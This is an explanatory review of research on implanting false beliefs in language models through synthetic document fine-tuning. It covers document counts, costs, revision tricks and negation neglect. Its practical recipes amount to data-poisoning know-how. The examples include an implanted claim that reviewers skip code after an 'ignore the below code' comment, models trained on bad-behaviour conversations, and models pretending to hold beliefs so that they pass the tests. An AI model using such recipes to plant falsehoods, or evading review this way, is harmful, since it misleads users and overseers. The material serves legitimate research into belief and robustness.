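# How hard it is to implant a belief in a language model through training data, and what output constraints cost

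## What does it mean for a language model to believe something?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about recipes, court cases and elections. A model's answers depend heavily on the text it learned from, so anyone who can change that text can influence the answers, as can anyone who controls what the model may output. Changing the training text is meant to change what the model believes, while controlling the output is meant to change only what it says. To distinguish the two, we need a usable account of what it means for a model to believe something, which depends on how models work.

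### Tokens and training

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given the prompt "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms each token's vector separately. The prediction comes from the last token's vector at the last layer. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and the stored numbers that govern the computation are the model's weights. To write a paragraph, the software picks a likely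 token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights over billions or trillions of tokens to make each actual next token more probable given the tokens before it. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. No term in that sum depends on whether the text is true. A model learns that cakes bake at 350 °F because recipes repeatedly give that temperature, and it would learn 450 °F in the same way if recipes gave that instead.

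Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations. They also have it write several answers to one prompt, ask people to rate them, and train it towards the higher-rated answers. Developers can add a stage between pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this stage to train the model on machine-written documents about the rules its developer wants it to follow.

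Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset of conversations or documents. Researchers often use low-rank adapters to do this with fewer computing resources. They freeze the original weights and, for each large weight matrix, train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) typically uses a rank of 64.

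An operator can also steer a finished model without changing its weights, through the system prompt. This is text that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it like any other text.

### A working definition and its difficulties

Researchers who implant beliefs need a definition of belief they can test. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) loosely define a model as believing a fact if its behaviour fits that fact across many different situations. They add that nobody is certain whether models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. Under their definition, belief comes in degrees. A model believes that cakes bake at 450 °F to the extent that it says so when asked, reasons from it, and acts on it when dealing with other subjects.

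The definition draws on the interpretationist view in philosophy, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Sceptics object that a language model cannot really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was trained for with how it manages to do it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success rather than for tracking the truth, but humans still track it in some domains, some of the time, because doing so helps. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Whether any given model does so is still an open question.

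A more practical difficulty is that a model can act on a claim in one context and reject it in another. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve a physics problem, but recognised it as false when shown the true and false accounts side by side. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* concludes that models lack crisp beliefs that anyone could simply check, and have "more of a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies", though its author concedes that humans are like this too.

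Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the worry into a measurement. They put 16 different questions about the same uncertain case to a model. For a patient who may have kidney disease, say, they ask how probable the disease is, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet at stated odds. Then they try to explain all the answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed link is

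logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). A higher z must always make "yes" more likely, while αⱼ and βⱼ set where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. If the model's answers hang together, a z inferred from some of them should predict the rest. For highly capable models it does, ranking the cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time where chance gives 50; for weaker models it does so much less well. That supports talk of belief as a useful shorthand for capable models, at least in one-off judgements about an uncertain matter. It doesn't oblige a sceptic to call the number a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, and their cases involve nothing that anyone had implanted.

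It can also be unclear whose belief a model's answer expresses. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about the same case several times and asked it repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in its answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning, so a single answer is a poor sample of what the weights encode. The belief might also belong to a character, since an assistant has a name and a manner, and the model may answer as that character would. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* tests this by training Qwen3 on documents that say, in effect, that a claim is false but Qwen3 believes it. If the model then acts on the claim, it is imitating what it has read about itself.

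Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs in a model's internal representations rather than in its behaviour. A model cannot collect on a bet, and its behaviour is almost entirely text, but researchers can inspect and alter every number in it. For a representation to count as belief-like, it must meet four criteria. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model should have learned, and coherent, so that rephrasing or negating a sentence changes it as logic requires. It should also work the same way across subjects, from the location of cities to the size of numbers, and the model should use it when generating text. The accuracy criterion is hard to apply to implanted beliefs, which are false by design. Researchers can get around this by using settled truths to find the representation, then looking for the implanted falsehoods in it. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge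 in a footnote that for models trained on synthetic or specially curated text, it may make more sense to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the model's training data.

### Facts and political positions

The oven temperature question has an agreed answer, so a researcher can write down the true claim and the false one and count how many of the model's answers support each. Herrmann and Levinstein give "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as an example of a sentence that cannot be used in such a test, because there is no agreed answer to score it against. They say the same of claims about string theory and multivitamins, so the problem is not limited to politics. But a political position usually also includes a judgement about what ought to happen, and no later discovery will settle that part.

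Political positions are therefore measured differently. A researcher can record how far the answers moved, and in which direction, compared with the same model before training or with a chosen group of people. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* uses separate interventions for facts and politics, training on synthetic documents to implant factual claims and on liberal or conservative conversations to implant political leanings. It then tests the leanings with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. Slocum and colleagues, who study facts, list normative beliefs among the things their study leaves out. Measuring how easily a model adopts a false fact, such as a wrong baking temperature, doesn't show how easily it would adopt a political view, such as one on taxation.

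### How researchers measure a belief

The simplest way to measure an implanted belief is to ask the model an open-ended question. A researcher asks what temperature to use for a sponge cake, and a second language model judges whether the reply better fits the implanted claim (450 °F) or the truth (350 °F). Slocum and colleagues discard replies that are too ambiguous to call, then calculate the implanted-belief rate, F/(F + T), where F is the number of replies that agree with the implanted claim and T is the number that agree with the truth. The formula also excludes refusals, so if a model declines half the questions, the rate describes only the other half. Researchers should also compare the rate with the same model's rate before it was trained on the implanted claim. If the true event was surprising and happened after the model's original training data ended, the model may already have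 found the invented version more likely.

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because the model picks between given options, such as 350 °F and 450 °F. Wang and colleagues also use an easier form with four options, which may not include the true answer. That form shows whether the model has learned the false story, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model prefers the story to the truth.

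A harder test gives the model two universe contexts and asks it to reason about which one describes the real world. A universe context is a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a given claim holds, with background and supporting reasons. For example, one context might describe bakers who preheat to 450 °F and work frozen butter into the batter, while the other describes bakers who use 350 °F and butter at room temperature. Because the true account is in the prompt, this test gives the model its best chance to fall back on what it knew before training.

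Other tests leave the claim out of the prompt. Slocum and colleagues ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A model that believes the 450 °F claim should use that temperature in the code, and its estimate should account for how running hotter affects an oven's lifespan. The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* similarly looks at related beliefs. A model that believes a planet was discovered in 2025 might also be expected to think it more likely that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

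A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in the model. Wang and colleagues build one from correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. They subtract the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones, which gives a direction in the model's internal space, and then measure where a statement about cakes falls along it. Slocum and colleagues count a belief as implanted on this measure only if the probe classifies the 450 °F statement as true and the 350 °F statement as false. The direction may, however, track something that accompanies truth in the probe's training examples, such as being widely accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of earlier probes of this general type on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40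 and 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences.

A model that is only pretending to believe something can pass the question-based measures. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that an ordinary model, told in a one-line system prompt to pretend that a false claim about honey was true, scored 100 per cent on all four of the question measures that Wang and colleagues had proposed. The author accepts that the measures work for models in ordinary use, where nobody is tampering with them. But someone developing a way to implant beliefs is altering the model on purpose, and the alteration might itself act as a hidden instruction to pretend. High scores on direct questions are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and stronger when indirect tasks, hostile questioning and probes agree with them.

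### Where control can enter

Suppose someone wants a model to say that cakes bake at 450 °F. They could train it on many recipe columns, textbook pages and oven manuals written as if 450 °F were the normal temperature. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) when a language model writes the documents and the training is fine-tuning. A propagandist could instead post the same pages on the web, where a developer might collect them for pretraining.

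Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly. AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues test, takes an instruction of the form "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350 °F → 450 °F". It treats part of the network as a lookup table, with the subject of the sentence as the key and the temperature as the value, and replaces the value. This format suits a single short sentence, but a fuller story about cakes, with reasons and consequences, has to be split into many separate edits.

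The easiest place to intervene is the prompt. If an operator writes in the system prompt that professional bakers use 450 °F, the model may answer accordingly while that text is there. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so once the line is deleted, the model answers as it did before.

The last place the operator can intervene is the output. The operator can block the token "350" whenever the model is about to write it, which is a simple case of constrained decoding, or filter finished answers and withhold those that mention the true temperature. Neither method changes what the model computes beforehand, so it still ranks 350 °F as the likely answer, and a user who asks in Celsius can still get 175.

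Refusal training is harder to classify as a belief change or an output constraint, because it changes the weights just as SDF does. Refusal training and SDF differ in their aim, and measures of belief can show whether that aim was met. A developer who trains a model to decline questions about oven temperatures wants it not to discuss them. If the training does only that, a probe will still mark 350 °F as true, and the model will still use that temperature in any code it does write for a smart oven. It is harder to tell whether training has changed a model's political beliefs, since a model that repeats a government's position may have adopted it or may only have learned when to repeat it.

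## How many documents does it take to implant one false fact?

A few thousand short documents are usually enough if the claim is already plausible to the model. A claim that contradicts basic science takes tens of thousands, and even then the belief may not hold once the true account is presented alongside it. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of synthetic document fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues published the first in April 2025, testing the method on several commercial and open models. Slocum and colleagues published the second in October 2025, with an appendix that varies one factor at a time, including the number of documents.

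### Writing the documents

The work starts with the universe context. Slocum and colleagues give an example about Fibonacci ratios, a family of proportions that some traders look for in price charts. In this invented world, Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that fit the ratios. An institute in Oxford has confirmed the pattern in 14 million trades, Stanford researchers have explained it with brain scans, and a Swiss hedge fund has used it to improve its predictions by 23 per cent.

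The universe context is detailed so that the documents agree on the consequences of the false claim. If it included only the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one document might give the length of a year on Earth as 365 days and another might give a different length.

A language model then turns the context into documents in stages. In Wang and colleagues' version, it first condenses the context into a list of key facts. For each fact, the model proposes types of document that might naturally mention it, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then more specific ideas within each type. For the trading claim, "textbook" might become a chapter on limit orders for first-year finance students, and "news article" might become a profile of the hedge fund. Finally, the model writes several full texts for each idea. Starting with types and ideas makes the texts vary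 far more than if the model were simply asked 40,000 times for an article about Fibonacci trading.

The model then criticises each text and rewrites it, removing leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and sentences that reveal the true fact. Wang and colleagues first reported that this step made a drastic difference, but they added a correction in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted the claim, and revision was correcting those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helps more modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found one round of revision worth doing, but a second round left belief unchanged or slightly weaker.

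The training itself looks like a small extra helping of pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mostly use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It has already been through post-training, and they now train it to predict each synthetic document token by token. They put the same short tag in front of every document and leave the tag out of the quantity that training minimises:

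loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for all others. The model learns what tends to follow the tag but doesn't learn to write the tag itself. They also add one ordinary web page for every synthetic document, from a public collection called C4. Without these two measures, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in conversations that have little to do with it.

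### The dose

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. Belief in the false claim typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The documents average about 500 tokens, so this range is 1 to 5 million tokens, or very roughly ten to fifty novels.

At 10,000 documents, the implanted-belief rate was already high for claims that were false but not absurd, at least on open-ended questions and on multiple-choice questions that offer the true and the false answer. Increasing the number to 40,000 still raised the rate for absurd claims and on the harder test, in which the model compares the true universe context with the false one. Only four document counts were tested, so the threshold could lie anywhere in a fivefold range, and it depends on which test counts as success. Wang and colleagues used between 10,000 and 80,000 documents, and more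 documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried.

The full-size run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues put the price of generating them at about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, or about $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. At the same rates, the 10,000 documents that were enough for the more believable claims would cost about $20 or $4. Training costs extra and requires either the model's weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service.

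The model writing the documents can also refuse, though another capable model can often be used instead. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* reports trouble getting Claude to write documents for the false news stories that Wang and colleagues had used, so it uses a claim about honey spoiling instead. For a later claim, that bleach makes a good sports drink, the documents came from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

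The honey experiment also provides an outside check on the dose. Its author, who paid for it personally, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 documents three times, for a total of 30,000 document readings, or three quarters of Wang and colleagues' standard run. Scores on the four question-based measures rose from almost all zero before training to between 48 and 78 per cent. The author estimated from the original charts that the same amount of training on an egregiously false claim would have given between 45 and 80 per cent. The results roughly match the laboratory's, but the experiment tested only one claim, with about fifty questions per measure, and the author read the comparison figures off the charts by eye.

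Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught a model true news about as well as real articles did, and sometimes better. The news came from after the end of the model's training data. Because the real articles were about twice as long, the researchers matched the two sets by tokens rather than by number of documents. Teaching a model a new event would therefore probably take a similar amount of real text, though the comparison included no claims that contradicted what the model had already learned.

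### Why some claims need more than others

Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four classes by prior plausibility. A model's "knowledge cutoff" is the date its original training data ends.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What the model has to set against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of states in January 2025 | Nothing, since its training data ends earlier |
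| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened, but no basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that exposes the error on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Wang and colleagues had used the same scheme without the subtle class. Their claims from after the cutoff include a $5 billion "Gateway" project for AI research, in place of the $500 billion Stargate project that President Trump announced. Their egregious claims include the one about cakes at 450 °F and the idea that the result of a calculation depends on where on Earth one does it. In the test that shows the model both universe contexts, belief fell with every step from the most plausible class to the least.

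Sorting claims into classes takes judgement, and the results are sometimes odd. The egregious list of Wang and colleagues also includes the claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, which no law of nature rules out. To get a finer measure, Slocum and colleagues tried to predict success from how a model judged each claim before training. In one method, the model rated each claim from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings were fairly weak predictors.

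The model's probabilities worked much better. For a set of multiple-choice questions about the claim, each with a true option T and a false option F, one can record the probability the untrained model assigns to either option and calculate

s = (1/n) · Σᵢ log [p(Fᵢ) / (p(Fᵢ) + p(Tᵢ))].

If a model gives the false option a probability of 20 per cent and the true one 80 per cent, that question contributes log 0.2, or about −1.6. If it gives the false option only 1 per cent, the contribution is about −4.6. The less probability the model gives a false claim, the further s falls below zero. Slocum and colleagues used this kind of average to predict the implanted-belief rate after training, fitting an S-shaped curve through the 24 claims. On most of their measures r² was near 0.6, so the curve accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in that rate between claims.

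Anyone planning to implant a claim could run this check with a few dozen questions before producing any documents. The correlation slightly overstates how well the check works, because it measures how well the check predicts the model's agreement with the claim after training, and a model that already leaned towards the false version starts out agreeing more often. Some of the correlation would be there even if every claim gained the same amount from training. The curve is also fitted to 24 claims, all chosen by the same team.

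Wang and colleagues put the false universe context in the system prompt and found that this worked at least as well as training when the claim was believable, but much worse when it was egregious. An operator who controls the prompt therefore needs no documents to make a model repeat a believable falsehood, although a belief that comes from a prompt is much easier to dislodge by challenging the model. Slocum and colleagues found that adding a prompt to an already trained model helped marginally with subtle claims and with events before the cutoff, and significantly reduced belief in egregious claims.

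### Fewer documents, read more often

Since documents cost money to write, it would help if a model could be trained on the same ones several times. Slocum and colleagues tested this while keeping the number of training steps constant. Their standard run uses 40,000 documents in batches of 8, which takes 5,000 steps. Training on 2,000 documents twenty times each also takes 5,000 steps.

Substantially cutting the number of different documents did not reduce belief in the more plausible claims, but it did reduce belief in egregious ones. One egregious claim was that human reviewers always skip computer code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". After training on 40,000 different documents, the model sided with this claim in 80 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions. With 2,000 documents and the same amount of training, the figure was 50 per cent.

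In the dose experiment, a model that got 2,000 documents also got only 250 training steps, a twentieth of the full run. The weak results for plausible claims at that dose seem to reflect too little training more than too few texts, but for an absurd claim, the number of different texts matters separately from the amount of training.

The number of documents needed also depends on how the weights are trained. Slocum and colleagues found that a single pass over 40,000 documents implanted beliefs much less well with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, than with the usual rank-64 adapter, but ten passes with the rank-1 adapter produced strong belief. Wang and colleagues implanted egregious claims more firmly by training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct instead of an adapter, and found that belief rose with every additional pass over the same documents. The figure of ten thousand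 documents therefore applies to one pass with a medium-sized adapter and would change with other settings.

### What variety adds

If a model can learn from repeated passes over the same documents, perhaps the documents don't need to differ much either. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, they trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead of documents.

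Variety among the documents made little difference on direct questions about the claim. A model trained only on paraphrases repeated it about as readily as the others did. Variety helped a lot on the indirect tests, which leave the claim out of the prompt. Thousands of paraphrases of one text are enough to make a model say 450 °F when a user asks about cakes. Making the same temperature appear in a bakery's maintenance budget requires a range of documents, such as recipes, oven manuals, safety rules and trade magazines.

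This also helps explain a puzzling result in the earlier study. Wang and colleagues compared a million tokens of paraphrases with a million tokens of revised documents and found them about equally effective when the model had to weigh the two universe contexts against each other. They concluded that agreement with the universe context mattered most. But that test shows the model the claim directly, so it would miss the advantage that varied documents have on other tests.

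The form of the text also seems to matter. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with plain explanatory passages that stated the claim without any fictional setting, belief was weaker, even with the same number of tokens. They propose that variety helps because many different contexts force the model to connect the claim with the rest of what it has learned. The experiments are consistent with that explanation, but they measure only the end result.

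Language models do not naturally produce varied text. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (May 2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that its synthetic data at one point contained 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen". In response, the team prompted the writing model with randomly generated names and a list of things to avoid. The team also recommends generating about five documents first, reading them, correcting the universe context and the prompt, and repeating this until the documents are good. A corpus of 40,000 documents may be much less varied than one would expect from its size, and nobody will notice without reading some of them.

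### Conversations instead of documents

A more direct way to change an assistant's answers than training on documents is to train on sample conversations in which the assistant states the false claim. Slocum and colleagues generated these conversations much as they generated the documents, starting with types of question and ending with full exchanges. In one, a user designing a baking course for apprentice chefs asks for authoritative sources on baking temperatures. The assistant calls 450 °F the settled professional standard and cites a well-known textbook and two culinary schools.

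Conversations implanted the belief as strongly as documents did, but only when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Developers who fine-tune on conversations normally compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, because they want the model to learn to answer questions, not write them. The belief was weaker under that practice.

A developer's own fine-tuning service can limit how a model is trained on documents. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's service trained only on assistant replies, so they made each document the "reply" to a one-word user message. This implanted the beliefs more strongly, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then did much worse on general tests of ability. They could train Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on documents directly, which had little effect on such tests.

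### Larger models

More capable models do not seem to need more documents to believe a false claim, and may need fewer, even though they know more that contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, in models from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Size made little difference on open-ended questions, because even the small models scored close to the maximum. On the multiple-choice questions and in the comparison of universe contexts, larger models believed the claims as much as smaller ones or more.

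They suggest this is because larger models generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. A larger model has more knowledge that contradicts the claim, but it also learns more from each document, and over this range of model sizes the second effect seems at least to cancel the first.

The researchers got their strongest results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models they tried, and the largest of these took up the claims best. They had no way to train these models on plain documents, so they used conversations. If OpenAI's service still trained only on the replies, as it had for Wang and colleagues, then GPT-4.1 reached those rates with the method that had been weaker on Llama.

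Wang and colleagues had studied the same question using only egregious claims. Belief stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability, from Claude 3 Haiku to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in size. On the two tests that compared the true version of a claim with the false one, belief in the false version stayed level or rose with size.

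These comparisons warrant caution because Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe by trial and error on Llama 3.3 70B, which showed the highest belief of all the open models. That model may be easy to persuade, or the recipe may suit it. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, sometimes scored about 20 per cent lower on the harder tests. Developers should expect to adjust the recipe for an unfamiliar model.

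Model size may also affect which other beliefs change when a false one is implanted. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model with 3 billion weights adjusted its related beliefs in the expected direction, but its beliefs about unrelated control statements changed too. In a model with 8 billion weights, beliefs about the controls were more stable, but related beliefs adjusted less consistently. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a high implanted-belief rate in a very small model can come with damage to unrelated beliefs, which questions about the implanted claim would not reveal.

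### Practice in 2026

By 2026 developers were using the method on newer models, often for purposes other than implanting false facts. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on synthetic documents consistent with the principles it wants Claude to follow, as one of three steps to reduce misbehaviour. The post *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Both projects aimed to shape character and conduct, for which the documents need not contradict anything the model knows, so they provide little evidence about how many documents it takes to implant a false fact.

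Apollo Research's work is closer to the original use, since the team implants information and then tests whether the model acts on it. Its main models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly in 2025. Apollo's standard run and the run by Slocum and colleagues used almost the same amount of text, about 20.5 million tokens, but Apollo's was split into far fewer, longer documents, about 9,600 of roughly 2,100 tokens each. The two recipes therefore agree if tokens are a better unit of dose than documents. Apollo's team acknowledges that shorter documents might have given more variety.

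Apollo also compared a single pass over unique documents with three, five and seven passes over smaller sets, keeping the total at 20.5 million tokens. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though the model saw only about a third as many different documents. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition was at best harmless. However, Apollo doesn't sort its claims by plausibility, and it measures whether the model uses the information in a task.

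The main difficulty was getting the model to use the implanted fact. Apollo's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes models that recalled the implanted information when asked but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. Slocum and colleagues had tried to stop their models from mentioning the implanted fact too often. Apollo wanted its models to bring the fact up more, so it dropped the tag in front of the documents and, in some experiments, also left out the ordinary web pages.

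Making the documents match the task more closely also brought large improvements in some experiments. Suppose the task is to rewrite a program in TypeScript, and the implanted claim is that European regulators prefer defensive programming. Documents about regulators in general may not affect the code, but documents about what European rules require when someone rewrites a TypeScript service are more likely to. The team suspects that needing such a close match is mostly a weakness of smaller models. It also tried putting the wording of the test itself at the top of the training documents. That raised recall more than anything else, but it made some models write like web pages and left them useless as assistants.

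Another idea was to train only a little and exaggerate the result. At each token, a model produces a score for every possible next token, called a logit, from which it calculates the probabilities. One can run the trained and the original model side by side and push the scores further in the direction in which training had moved them:

logits = logits_trained + α · (logits_trained − logits_original).

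Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and a larger α amplifies whatever the training changed. If this method had worked well, it would have reduced the number of documents needed. But its gain over somewhat longer training was too small to justify running two models at once, though the team spent little time tuning it.

Apollo also reports side effects that the earlier studies hardly mentioned. Some trained models seemed to lose the ability to end an answer. They replied normally, then continued with random tokens or what looked like a scraped web page. This happened in 2 to 10 per cent of cases with gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. After a reader asked about general ability, the team ran two standard tests, one of following instructions and one of knowledge and reasoning, and found that the trained models had become worse. The reader had suggested that the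 lack of web pages in the training data might be the cause, because a model trained only on new material can lose some of what it learned before. Wang and colleagues' results with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama show that this damage isn't inevitable.

The order of training may be part of the problem. All these recipes put a finished assistant through something like pretraining again, which Apollo's team itself calls far from ideal. Another researcher replied under the post that his group inserts the synthetic documents before the model learns to be an assistant, using a 120-billion-weight model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. He said this model acts on the implanted information and is as capable as one that never saw the documents. His group had not yet published the work, and the approach takes considerably more effort and computing than adding an adapter to a finished model.

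## Must the training data be consistent, credible or even affirm the claim?

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of a synthetic document help implant a belief. They started with poor drafts that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the false claim only vaguely, and still had placeholders where names belonged. They then asked Claude to revise the drafts with a different aim each time. Belief rose substantially when the revision removed contradictions with the universe context, and also when it made the documents state the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. An obviously artificial recipe that gives 450 °F should therefore implant the claim better than a convincing magazine article that mentions "a hot oven".

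The standing of the sources hardly mattered either. The researchers first replaced every invented person and institution in their finished documents with a real, respected one, then with a believable invented one, and finally removed all names and affiliations. None of this changed how strongly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests, mainly the one in which the model compares the true and false universe contexts, which are highly technical. But that revision also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

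When asked before training to rate the documents' realism, Llama 3.3 70B judged those on most subjects to be highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as documents that opened with a warning that they were fake. Training on them changed its beliefs anyway. Before training one copy of the model on the false documents, the researchers taught it about synthetic document fine-tuning by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post in which Wang and colleagues had described the technique. That copy believed the claims as strongly as one that had never seen the post.

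### Documents that call their own claim false

In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents that were explicitly labelled as false. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. A less outlandish claim was that Brennan Holloway, a fictional man, works as a dentist. For each claim they generated about 10,000 documents written as if it were true, including online discussions of whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They then added several sentences at the top and bottom of each document saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

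Mayne and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on each claim and asked it 50 questions of four kinds, some of which tested whether it was only parroting the claim. On average, the rate of belief rose from 2.5 per cent before training to 88.6 per cent afterwards. Training on the same documents without warnings produced a rate of 92.4 per cent, so the warnings lowered it by less than four points. The rate was similar when they added further reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They call this negation neglect and found it in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

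When the researchers put the same documents in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the rate was only 15.3 per cent, so the model could understand the warnings.

Other labels worked no better. The team tried four on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including a statement that the document was fiction and one that gave the claim a 3 per cent chance of being true. Belief rose from 12.0 per cent to more than 97 per cent with each label.

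Two changes to the documents did reduce belief. Adding the true version of events, for instance that Noah Lyles won the 100 metres, brought it down to 39.9 per cent, and belief stayed highest for the more plausible claims. The second change was to write new documents that treated the claim as a myth and denied it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". This was tested on two claims, and belief fell to 0 per cent for one and 7 per cent for the other.

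The 7 per cent rate came from the claim that Holloway is a dentist. After training on thousands of statements that he is not one, the model answered an open question by saying he wasn't, but still filled in "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him. The documents had trained it to associate the name with the job, and it had no other information about him to fill in. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

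The effect can extend from facts to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, each preceded by a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model picked up the bad behaviour at rates comparable to when it was trained on the same conversations without warnings, although some other models did not.

In July 2026 Penman, an independent researcher, repeated part of the work on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using the original documents for Sheeran and the dentist. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports how often the trained model gave a coherent answer that treated the claim as false. For Sheeran the figure was 22 per cent with or without warnings. For the dentist it was zero with warnings and 30 per cent without, though the 30 per cent figure varied widely between runs. Penman also wrote new documents about 24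 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. With warnings attached, the model treated the claims as false 1 per cent of the time for the novelists and 12 per cent for the rest.

Negation neglect also makes the research note on Qwen3's persona harder to interpret. The note's training documents call a claim false but attribute it to Qwen3, so a model that acts on the claim after training may simply have failed to learn that the claim is false.

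### Why training ignores the warning

The training objective offers part of the answer. Suppose a document consists of a warning w followed by a false story c. Training lowers

−log p(w) − log p(c | w),

so the model has to make the story more probable after the warning. It could raise the story's probability only where a warning comes first, or it could raise it everywhere. Both options fit the documents, but a user who asks who won the 100 metres doesn't start with a warning, so only the first option gives the right answer. A warning at the bottom is of even less use, because the model has to predict the story before reaching it. If the sentence itself says that Sheeran "did not win", the model must learn to predict those words, and training pushes directly against the false version.

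Mayne and colleagues argue that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning that training tends to find that solution even when another fits the data equally well. They tested this on the smaller Qwen3.5 model with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained the model on documents full of warnings, together with answers it had given to 150 questions before this training, which denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model rejected the eruption in conversation, while its loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. The researchers then dropped the answers and continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

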